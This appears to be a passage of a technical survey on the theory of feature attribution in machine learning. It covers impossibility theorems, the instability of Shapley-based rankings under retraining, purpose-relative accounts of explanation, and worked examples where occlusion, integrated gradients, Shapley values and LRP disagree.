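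The general theorem needs only mild assumptions. The person's goal must depend on the model's outputs before and after the input changes, and changing the input must sometimes achieve the goal when leaving it unchanged would not. The possible inputs must also include a line segment longer than the distance the person can move. Under these conditions, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. Linear models avoid this problem because the same direction works everywhere.

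A jump in the explanation may not be a fault. Suppose the lender requires the higher of an applicant's two ratings to be at least 3, and an applicant can change their ratings by a distance of at most 1. Someone with ratings of (2, 1.99) can succeed only by raising the first, and someone with (1.99, 2) only by raising the second. These almost identical applicants receive different advice, and both are advised correctly. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing an explanation to contain several attributions, so that a person with ratings of (2, 2) would see both options.

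### Guessing how a model behaves nearby

Kumar and colleagues used a parabola to show that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even though raising the feature would lower the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result, which covers every method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, as do integrated gradients under mild conditions.

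Consider two models with a single feature, whose value is 2 and whose reference is 0:

- Model A is 1 + x/2.
- Model B is 1 + x up to x = 1.5, and 4 − x above that.

Both models output 2 at the input and 1 at the reference, so completeness forces an attribution of +1 for both. But raising x increases A's output and lowers B's. Anyone who sees only the +1 cannot tell the two models apart. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, and they could do equally well without the attribution.

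The general proof works in the same way. We choose how the model should behave near the input, then change its behaviour elsewhere so that its average over the reference distribution produces whatever attribution we like. This requires a reference distribution with some weight outside the neighbourhood and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem showed only that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, possibly a remote one, whereas here the failure occurs around the input being explained.

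Bilodeau and colleagues proved that having both completeness and linearity guarantees nothing about local behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes this result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although Shapley values have both. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it distinguishes model A, where it is ½, from model B, where it is −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient can always detect whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough, though it can fail for larger ones.

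Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the attribution and the slope had different signs at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded much to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images every method was close to chance, but those tests concerned single pixels, which few users care about.

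The theorem covers conclusions drawn from attributions at one input. If we also compute them at x = 2.1, we get 1.05 for model A and 0.9 for model B, which makes the direction clear. But anyone who can do this could run the model at 2.1 instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In one of their examples, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the question is whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

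### Short explanations of complicated models

There is also a limit on how short a complete and correct explanation can be. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. An explanation from which we could reproduce the model exactly would amount to a program that computes it, so, apart from the constant, it can't be shorter than the model's complexity. Any explanation shorter than that must be wrong about some inputs or fail to cover them.

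Most possible models have no short description. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a model could answer yes or no to each. There are so few programs shorter than a million bits that they can describe only a tiny fraction of these models. Trained models are not typical, however, and max(x1, x2) has a very short program. We also can't measure how close a given explanation comes to the limit, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

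*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) applies similar ideas to generative models and presents four conditions that cannot all hold:

- the relation between inputs and outputs is complex;
- the model performs well;
- the explanations are completely faithful;
- the explanations are short.

The paper treats complexity as usually unavoidable and recommends useful explanations that are not completely faithful, except where a simpler, less capable model would be acceptable. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For the function max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), the statement "lowering x2 to 0 leaves the output at 2" is short and exactly true.

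### Retraining with correlated features

All these theorems concern explanations of one trained model. Caraker and colleagues consider what happens when someone retrains the model. Training usually involves randomness, such as which rows of data each step uses, so a second run can produce a different model.

Suppose that the two credit ratings were equal for every past borrower. Several models then fit the records equally well, and training could produce any of them. For a borrower with two ratings of 2, and zero as the reference, three of these models give:

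| Model | Output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| x2 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| max(x1, x2) | 2 | (1, 1) |

Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their Shapley values across a data set. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: whenever a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
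- Stable: the ranking is the same for all the models that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

They assume what they call the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features in a correlated group, there must be one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second. The proof then takes four steps:

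1. Take two such features, j and k. One model gives j more importance and another gives k more.
2. A complete ranking must place one above the other. Suppose it places j above k.
3. A stable ranking must also place j above k for the model that gives k more importance.
4. A ranking faithful to that model must place k above j, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked this proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof is short because their definition of stability already rules out a ranking that depends on the model. They point out that Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is much deeper, because the conflict remains there even though the group's ranking may depend on everyone's votes. The interest of their result therefore depends mostly on whether training really produces models that disagree.

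The argument relies on symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives another model that predicts equally well, with their importances swapped. As long as the training procedure doesn't favour either feature, each should have the higher importance half the time.

This argument requires the features to be interchangeable, and a high correlation alone doesn't make them so. In records of 32,581 Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86. But age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and the ranking of the two features was stable. In a breast cancer data set, two measurements of cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order reversed 48% of the time, which is close to chance. The paper's subtitle mentions only correlation, so it slightly overstates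 the result.

The training method affects how unequal the importances become. Gradient boosting adds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The feature used for the first split takes up much of the signal it shares with the others, so later trees gain less from using them. For a correlation of ρ, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the first feature's importance and that of the others. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3, but the ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5 when they counted how often trees of various depths used each feature, so the formula is only a rough guide. A random forest trains its trees independently, so no feature keeps an early advantage and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

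### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues conclude that two families of methods remain. One explains a single model and ranks every pair, but its rankings change when the model is retrained. The other averages over many models, which makes its rankings stable but produces ties.

This classification leaves out rankings such as alphabetical order, which is stable and complete but contradicts about half the models on any symmetric pair. Caraker and colleagues exclude such rankings because a tie would contradict none of the models. They also exclude explanations that don't give a definite ranking, such as a statement that income ranks above debt in 60% of retrained models.

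Their remedy is an averaging method called DASH (diversified aggregation of SHAP). The user trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, averages the size of each feature's Shapley values within each model, and then averages the results across models. In the example of equal ratings, averaging the models x1 and x2 gives (1, 1). With real data the averages will almost never be equal, so the user needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the difference between two features' averages by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

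On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model made no difference, because the variation came from training. Features closer in importance require more models. If the difference in their importance has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ across models, keeping reversals to 5% takes about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models.

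For the two measurements of cell size, the formula gives about 120 models. The reversal rate was 45% with single models and still 30% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues report that it fell to zero with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would be the same.

Averaging also changes what the explanation is about. If the bank uses the model x1, the second rating does not affect any of its decisions, yet the averaged explanation gives the two ratings equal importance. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge the difference between explaining one model and explaining what a training procedure tends to learn. For someone debugging a model in use, they recommend reporting that model's own Shapley values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

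The difference matters in one of their simulations, which involved 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models, and for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Averaging made the main reason stable for everyone. But a lender that has to explain a decision it made needs the reason from the model it used.

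### How common the instability is

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public data sets, using different random seeds. They counted a data set as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. They found that 52 data sets (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

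They call 68% a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often fails to reveal a pair that is just at the 10% limit. But the survey can also overcount. A pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the limit, and one pair is enough to make a data set count as unstable, while large data sets may contain hundreds. The reversal may also involve two features ranked too low for any report to mention. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common somewhere in a ranking, but it doesn't show that 68% of explanations are unreliable.

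Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the problem. When the boosting software used every row and column at each step, it gave the same ranking for every seed. But when Caraker and colleagues trained it on different random selections of 80% of the rows in the breast cancer data, the order of some pairs reversed again. A bank that updates its records every month could see the same reversals.

### One method or one theory

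A universal method would have to suit every user. If the applicant needs advice that works and the regulator insists that explanations never change abruptly between similar people, then for some models no single method suits both. Supporters of Shapley values can reply that they never claimed either property for the method. That reply is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which concerns other axioms, but it means the method is universal only for people who want what those axioms provide.

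A common formalism does not face this difficulty, and the proofs depend on one. Bilodeau and colleagues could cover every complete and linear method because they defined an attribution method as any function that takes a model, a reference distribution and an input, and returns scores. Caraker and colleagues describe methods by their stability, by how often they contradict individual models and by whether they allow ties, then work out which combinations are possible. Voting theory developed in a similar way. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings meets all of a short list of conditions, and economists then studied which conditions each rule fails to meet.

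The theorems imply that a common criterion of correctness can't require all the conflicting properties at once, because no explanation would meet it. Some of the conflicts disappear if an explanation may contain ties, several options or scores for a network's internal constants, but these additions are not equally useful to everyone. A lender could easily write in a refusal letter that income and debt mattered about equally. Scores for the internal constants would mean nothing to the applicant, although an engineer might want them.

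## The case for many theories, one for each purpose

A rejected loan applicant and an engineer fixing the lender's software want different things from an explanation. Pluralists about explanation argue that the request "explain this prediction" is incomplete because it leaves out what the person wants to find out. If they are right, a theory has to start from the purpose of the explanation, and different purposes may need different theories.

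### One loan model, three questions

Suppose the bank has scored four applicants, two from each of two towns. The score is still three times income minus twice debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 10 or above.

| Town | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 1 | 13 | loan |
| North | 4 | 1 | 10 | loan |
| South | 5 | 2 | 11 | loan |
| South | 4 | 3 | 6 | refusal |

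The refused applicant asks what would have got them the loan. The score was 4 points short, so either a debt of 1 or an income of 5⅓ would have been enough. Researchers call this kind of answer a counterfactual explanation.

An auditor asks whether applicants from both towns do equally well. The bank accepted everyone from the north and half the applicants from the south. A list of contributions to one person's score doesn't contain these rates. It could also mislead the auditor, because the model never reads the town, so the town's interventional Shapley value is zero for everybody.

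A developer asks why the average score is 11.5 in the north and 8.5 in the south. Average income is 4.5 in both towns, but average debt is 1 in the north and 2.5 in the south, so debt accounts for the whole 3-point gap. This attribution divides the difference between two averages instead of the refused applicant's score.

All three answers are correct, but each would be of little use to the other two people. Karimi sorted such questions into six kinds but expected a single causal model to answer them all. Here, too, all three answers come from one formula and four records. The dispute is over whether one theory can determine what to compute from them.

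### Statistics that need a question

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to summaries such as the mean and the median. A statistician reduces a large data set to a few numbers, and an explanation method does the same to a complicated function. Formally, an explanation method takes a model f, a data distribution D and an input x, and returns a list of numbers F(f, D, x), though methods such as LRP also need the network's weights. The definition covers SHAP, LIME and the gradient, as well as error rates, fairness measures and the nearest input with a different outcome.

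According to Bordt and colleagues, a list of numbers that fits this definition also needs an interpretation to be useful. This means that the numbers must make some everyday question precise, and their connection to that question must be clear. Counterfactual explanations have an interpretation because they answer the question of what would have to change for the output to be different.

There are two common ways to argue that a formal definition captures an everyday idea. One is to show that different attempts to define it agree, as happened in the 1930s when mathematicians defined computability in several ways that turned out to be equivalent. The other is to list properties that any definition should have and prove that only one candidate has them all. The first argument doesn't work for feature attribution, because methods meant to find the important features give different answers. Shapley's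 theorem seems to provide the second, but only after someone has chosen a value function.

Attribution methods can give different scores and still be meaningful, so Bordt and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that many lack an interpretation. The mean and median of people's incomes also differ, and each has a clear meaning. Similarly, occlusion gives x1 a score of 1 at (2, 1), which is how far max(x1, x2) falls when we set x1 to zero. The different scores show that "Which features are important?" is too vague to have one answer, but each method may still give the answer to a narrower question.

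The advice for auditors is to use a fairness measure where one exists, rather than infer fairness from a general-purpose explanation. If the measure shows that the model is unfair, an explanation may help a developer find out why, as it did with the two towns.

Bordt and colleagues also expect people to misread explanations. Scientists often misread a p-value as the probability that the hypothesis under test is true, when it is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis were true. Explanations are at least as complicated as p-values, so they will mostly help experts, though counterfactuals are an exception. Other researchers hope that a model's explanation will build trust by working like a person's account of their own decision. Bordt and colleagues reply that trust is too broad for any single statistic to capture.

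### What researchers want explanations for

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 conference papers. Most proposed new methods, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 20% emphasised theory, but usually about side issues. Of all the papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what the model does, while only 11% claimed to include a study with users.

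Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they should do and how to test whether they do it. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who receives it. A heatmap may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram that the radiologist has already seen, without helping with diagnosis or treatment. A counterfactual may correctly show that a younger applicant would have got the loan, but the applicant can't change their age. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, and to test whether the explanation helps with a specific task.

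Of the 34 researchers and practitioners questioned, 70.6% had used feature attribution. Respondents could give several answers to each question. The most common goals were finding patterns in data (58.8%), increasing trust (58.8%) and debugging (52.9%), while only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

The use of 16 attribution techniques would not be a problem if people had matched them to different purposes, and Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this possibility. But the main reasons for choosing a method were ease of use (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research. The published list of reasons doesn't include suitability for the task, so we can't tell from the survey how many people considered it.

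Both samples have limits. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to extract only what the papers claimed. They checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, which leaves a wide margin of error. Using the same procedure on papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference, they found even fewer formal definitions (0% and 3.6%). The questionnaire had few respondents, 70.6% of them academics, and people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. That could partly account for the 76.5% who said the methods had helped at least moderately. It is less likely to account for how many couldn't check an explanation's quality, because satisfied users would probably report fewer difficulties.

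Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections to developing a theory. The first is that existing methods may be so flawed that building a theory on them would waste effort. They answer that they want goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about present ones. The second is that new methods may bring practical benefits sooner. They answer that sound principles will bring greater benefits in the long run, but this is more a hope than an argument. The third is that a consensus may emerge from practice, as it did in deep learning, where successful methods came before the theory. They answer this one better, pointing out that deep learning researchers could measure the accuracy of predictions and see it improve, while explainability researchers have no comparable sign of progress.

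They don't want a single benchmark for every use, but they stop short of full pluralism and call a formal definition of explanation the field's "holy grail".

### Philosophers on why-questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that a why-question compares a fact with alternatives, which people often leave unstated. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean why Adam and not someone else, or why the apple and not something else. Similarly, "Why did the bank refuse me?" may mean "instead of lending to me" or "when it accepted my neighbour". Answering the first question requires the threshold of 10, and answering the second requires the neighbour's income and debt.

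This helps with the problem of references, since each reference in the loan example answered a different question. *Explanation from Specification*, a 2020 paper applying van Fraassen's theory to machine learning, adds that people also ask "why" to request a justification, a purpose or a motive. If an applicant wants the bank to justify its rule, no division of the score will answer the question.

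For Peter Gärdenfors, an explanation is information that would have made a fact less surprising to a particular person, given what that person already knows. In an example that Harding and colleagues adapt from him, Alice comes home with a tan and says she was in Rome. This is a good explanation for a friend who assumes Rome was sunny, but a poor one for a friend who knows it rained there all week.

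Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, resist this approach. They hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, and that whether anyone understands it is a separate matter. One traditional account they accept requires a valid deduction from particular facts and at least one law. They apply it to a neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Anyone who lists the network's weights, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins can deduce the output. Extra layers make the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still valid. People usually lack an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

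The distinction is useful, because a true account doesn't become false when a reader fails to follow it. But it offers little to anyone hoping for a unified theory. In this sense, the refused applicant has an explanation once the bank reveals its formula, but may still not know what to change. People with different purposes still have to choose among different interpretations. Erasmus and colleagues are also pluralists in a way, since they accept four kinds of explanation and let users pick the one that suits their aims.

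### Making the purpose part of the theory

Different questions could still share one theory if the theory took the purpose as an input. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability this way in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the conclusions the purpose requires.

Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. The model is a linear function of nine features, such as the patient's age and the activity of known brain areas. It is highly explainable for research because researchers can easily compare it with earlier studies. Nyrup and Robinson consider doctors separately, because doctors may need to draw other conclusions when they decide whether to adopt the model or reason about a patient.

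The definition may seem to let in too much. If a patient's relatives believe in astrology and want only a coherent story about why the patient won't wake up, an account of the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people usually want the story to be true as well, and that anyone who offered the relatives only a coherent story would be open to ethical criticism. This reply moves the objection from the explanation to its purpose, so it works only if someone examines the purpose. More than half of the questionnaire respondents wanted to increase trust, and a false explanation could do that. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) asks why, if trust were the only aim, developers shouldn't offer doctors a "hypnotizing explanation".

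Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express the purpose as a decision problem, with a set of actions a, a set of possible states of the world s, the probability of each state, and a utility u(a, s) for each combination. The most that any explanation could add to the performance of an ideal decision-maker is

E_x[ max_a E[u(a, s) | x] ] − max_a E[u(a, s)],

the expected utility of someone who makes perfect use of the features x, minus that of someone who ignores them.

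In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while doing no biopsy is always worth ½. If 40% of patients have the disease, a doctor who knows nothing else should never do a biopsy, and the average value is ½. A scan that showed for certain whether each patient had the disease would raise the average to 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · ½ = 0.7, so the limit is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Using real hospital records, they estimated the limit at about 0.12.

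They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from those two things, so it can't contain any more information about the patient. If explanations help people, it is by helping them use information they already had.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The framework accounts for the second result, because most of the explanations contained little that people hadn't already used. The first result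 shows a problem with judging explanations only by task performance, since random highlighting would then count as nearly as good as highlighting the words that mattered to the model.

### Explanation as teaching

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, model the listener in more detail. In their framework, Bayesian teaching, a teacher chooses an explanation e to lead a learner to a target belief Θ. The probability of choosing e is

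P_T(e | Θ) = P_L(Θ | e) P(e) / Σ_e′ P_L(Θ | e′) P(e′).

Here P_L(Θ | e) is how strongly the learner would believe Θ after receiving e, and P(e) is a prior preference, for example for short explanations. The sum is over all explanations available to the teacher.

For instance, a lender wants to teach a customer that it counts only the higher of two credit ratings. The customer thinks it equally likely that the lender counts the first rating, the second or the higher one. The teacher can show past cases and has no prior preference among these four options:

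| Cases shown | Rules that fit | Belief in "higher" | Chance of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) gives 2 | first, higher | 1/2 | 3/14 |
| (1, 2) gives 2 | second, higher | 1/2 | 3/14 |
| (2, 2) gives 2 | all three | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give 2 | higher | 1 | 3/7 |

This customer needs two cases to be sure. Another customer might assume that the lender treats the ratings alike, and wonder whether it uses the higher, the lower or the average. The first case alone would be enough for that customer.

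Yang and colleagues recast existing methods in these terms. For SHAP, the target is the model's prediction, the explanation is a list of attributions, and the learner is a linear model that adds them up. For RISE, which masks parts of an image, the learner is the image classifier applied to the masked image. The framework fits loosely until someone specifies a realistic learner, because an image classifier is a poor model of a doctor. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to test learner models on people and to build separate ones for groups such as engineers and clinicians.

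There is some evidence that modelling the listener helps. In the experiment in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people at first expected an AI system to classify things as they would themselves. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching weakened this assumption and improved their predictions of the system's answers. However, helping people predict a model is only one purpose of an explanation.

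The framework lets the user choose the target belief. A doctor who asks why the system diagnosed cancer in one patient needs to know what would change the decision for that image, while a chief radiologist deciding which images the system can handle alone needs to know where it tends to go wrong. The formula also doesn't require the target belief to be true. A teacher could use it to convince customers, falsely, that the lender averages their ratings, if some selection of cases made that look likely.

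### What all purposes might share

Truth is the most obvious requirement that all the theories could share. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases, though perhaps not when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The requirement is also imprecise, since different tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same method.

In Harding and colleagues' account, "because" always reports a cause, but the purpose of an explanation varies, and a good explanation leads the listener to better decisions. In one of their examples, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own house nearby also has a thatched roof, thinks four possibilities equally likely: the roof caused the fire, the drought did, either would have been enough, or it took both. If someone tells him "because the roof was thatched", he can rule out the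 drought alone, and the probability that thatch matters rises from ¾ to 1. If he hears "because of the drought" instead, he can rule out the roof alone, and the probability falls to ⅔. Both answers are true in two of the four cases, but only the first gives Bob a good reason to replace his roof.

A core of this kind excludes astrology and hypnosis, but it leaves most of the choice between explanations open. In the running example, it is faithful to say that x2 makes no difference while x1 is present, and also faithful to say that x2 adds 1 when x1 is absent. Which statement a person needs depends on their purpose.

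*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper listed for a 2026 machine-learning conference, suggests a way to serve several purposes without writing a separate explanation for each audience. The bank would keep one record of a decision, mark the answer to each legitimate question in it, and show where the answers differ. This could work well for the applicant and for a regulator reviewing the same refusal, but the auditor comparing the two towns would still need the other three applicants' records.

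## Where the frameworks give different answers for the same model

Even if a bank recorded every framework's answer about a loan decision, it would still have to explain why some answers conflict. For some models, at least the methods that produce scores agree. Starting with those models makes it easier to see which choices cause the disagreement in other models.

### Models on which the methods agree

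Samek and colleagues proved that occlusion, Taylor decomposition and Shapley values coincide for linear models without an added constant, if all three use zero as the reference. In such a model, each feature contributes its weight times its value, w_i x_i. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when the feature is set to zero, which is w_i x_i. The Taylor term is the slope, w_i, times the distance from zero, x_i. The Shapley value averages what the feature adds to different sets of other features, which is always w_i x_i. Integrated gradients and LRP-0 give the same result, so all five methods assign the refused applicant +12 for income and −6 for debt.

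For other models, fewer of these links survive. Samek and colleagues summarise them in a table, shown here in slightly shortened form:

| Model | Method | Shapley | Taylor | Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Occlusion, integrated gradients, LRP-0 | yes | yes | (yes) |
| Sum of one function per feature | Occlusion | yes | – | – |
| Deep ReLU network | Occlusion | – | – | – |
| Deep ReLU network | Integrated gradients from zero | – | yes | – |
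| Deep ReLU network | LRP-0 | – | yes | yes |
| Deep ReLU network | LRP-γ and similar rules | – | – | yes |

A dash doesn't always mean that two methods disagree. In these ReLU networks, integrated gradients and LRP-0 both equal the same Taylor decomposition, so integrated gradients also matches a deep Taylor rule. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, integrated gradients gives each feature the full change in its own function, which is its Shapley value.

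The results for ReLU networks require that the units have no bias terms. Doubling the input then doubles every activation, so no unit switches on or off along the straight line from zero to the input. The slopes are constant along that line, so averaging them, taking them near zero and passing them back through the layers all give the same result. For max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), that result is (2, 0). Shapley values and occlusion can give different results because they also use the input (0, 1), which is off the line and has x2 as the larger feature.

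A single constant in the model is enough to make the methods disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, with zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives 1, multiplying the input by the slope near zero gives 2, and multiplying it by the slope at x = 2 gives 0.

The table omits rate-distortion explanation. Samek and colleagues mention it only in passing, and it gives different answers from the other methods even on linear models.

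### Shares or a sufficient set

Take f = x1 + x2 + x3 at the input (1, 2, −2), where the output is 1, with zero as the reference. The model is linear, so the Shapley values are (1, 2, −2), and LRP-0 gives the same scores. But x1 alone also produces an output of 1, because the other two features cancel. The smallest set with no distortion is therefore {x1}, although x1 has the smallest score in absolute value.

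We can't get this set by taking the top-scoring features, either. Ignoring signs, x2 and x3 have the largest scores, and keeping only those two gives an output of 0.

The result depends on a fixed reference. Macdonald and colleagues fill in absent features at random, and their distortion includes the variance of the output. Suppose each absent feature is −1 or 1 with equal chance. The average is still zero, so the Shapley values don't change, but every absent feature now adds ½ to the distortion.

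| Features kept | Distortion, absent features at 0 | Distortion, absent features at −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 2 |
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

With random filling, only the full set has no distortion. If we allow a distortion of 1, the answer is {x1} again. The table also shows that keeping more features can increase the distortion, which is an awkward property of the definition. With the fixed reference, adding x2 to {x1} raises the distortion from 0 to 2 because x3 no longer cancels x2.

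Which answer is better depends on how it will be used. Suppose the three terms are a bank's points for income, savings and living in the southern town. Someone who wants a short description that reproduces the score needs only the income. An auditor needs the −2 for living in the south, which the smallest set would leave out. This is a strong reason to use shares in an audit, but it doesn't show that the set is wrong as a summary. An experiment could compare the two directly on a task such as predicting the model's output from a few features.

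Nobody has to choose one answer for all uses. With a fixed reference, both answers can be computed from the same eight outputs, one for each subset of the features, and a bank could report both. A theory that allows only one kind of answer would exclude the other.

### The function or the network

The running example adds another source of disagreement. These are the answers for max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), with zero as the reference wherever a method needs one:

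| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, Taylor near zero, LRP-0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Deep Taylor (positive-weight rule) on ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 | 1 |
| Deep Taylor on ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) | 2 | 0 |
| Deep Taylor on the network of Montavon and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest set with no distortion | in the set | left out |

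The deep Taylor rows apply one rule to three networks that give the same output for every non-negative input. A theory based only on inputs and outputs must therefore give all three the same explanation. It can't produce both (1, 1) and (2, 0), however many settings it has, unless someone chooses the settings by looking inside the network.

A theory that starts from the network can cover both methods that use the network's internal structure and methods that ignore it, such as occlusion. This is a reason to prefer network-based theories as a common formalism, but it doesn't show that explanations ought to depend on the network.

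Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. People assign credit for an outcome to its inputs without referring to how the outcome was calculated. A network with more weights than it needs can also represent one function in several ways, and the random start of training may determine which one it reaches. The explanation of a decision shouldn't depend on that chance. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) similarly warns that attributions could otherwise reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

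Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks:

ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) ) and ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) ).

The two networks differ internally only when x1 is below 1, and then both output zero. At (3, 1), both output 1. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left network and (2, −1) for the right. The left network subtracts 1 after x1 has entered the total, and DeepLIFT scales down both features' scores to account for it. The right network subtracts the 1 from x1 alone.

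Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule fails. The chain rule lets us multiply slopes from one layer to the next, but DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios of finite changes instead. The formula in their paper doesn't demonstrate the failure, though, because the intermediate change cancels and the two sides are equal. The problem arises when several features feed into one unit, as in the example.

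Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, give a more damaging example. They placed four images in a grid and gave each its own classifier, so that the other three images could not affect its score. They then added two units that both collected activity from those other images. One unit raised the score and the other lowered it by the same amount, so the score did not change. The positive-weight rule follows only positive contributions, so it assigned nearly all the relevance to images that had no influence on the score.

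Suppose a network computes x1 + 10·x2 − 10·x2, with a separate unit for each term. Changing x2 never changes the output, because its two terms cancel. At (2, 1) the output is 2, and the positive contributions are 2 from x1 and 10 from x2. The rule divides the output in proportion to these contributions, so x1 gets a sixth of the relevance, or 1/3, and x2 gets the other 5/3.

The network was built to make the rule fail, and training may rarely produce such exact cancellation. But the example shows that the method can't be defended just by saying that its scores describe the network's inner workings, because the score for x2 omits the unit that cancels x2's contribution.

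In a footnote, Janzing and colleagues call the axiom of implementation invariance pointless if it concerns functions rather than algorithms. If we want to explain a function, two networks that compute it are just two descriptions of one object, so the axiom rules nothing out. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the objection. The axiom does rule something out if we apply it to algorithms, but then its supporters have to explain why differences between algorithms shouldn't count.

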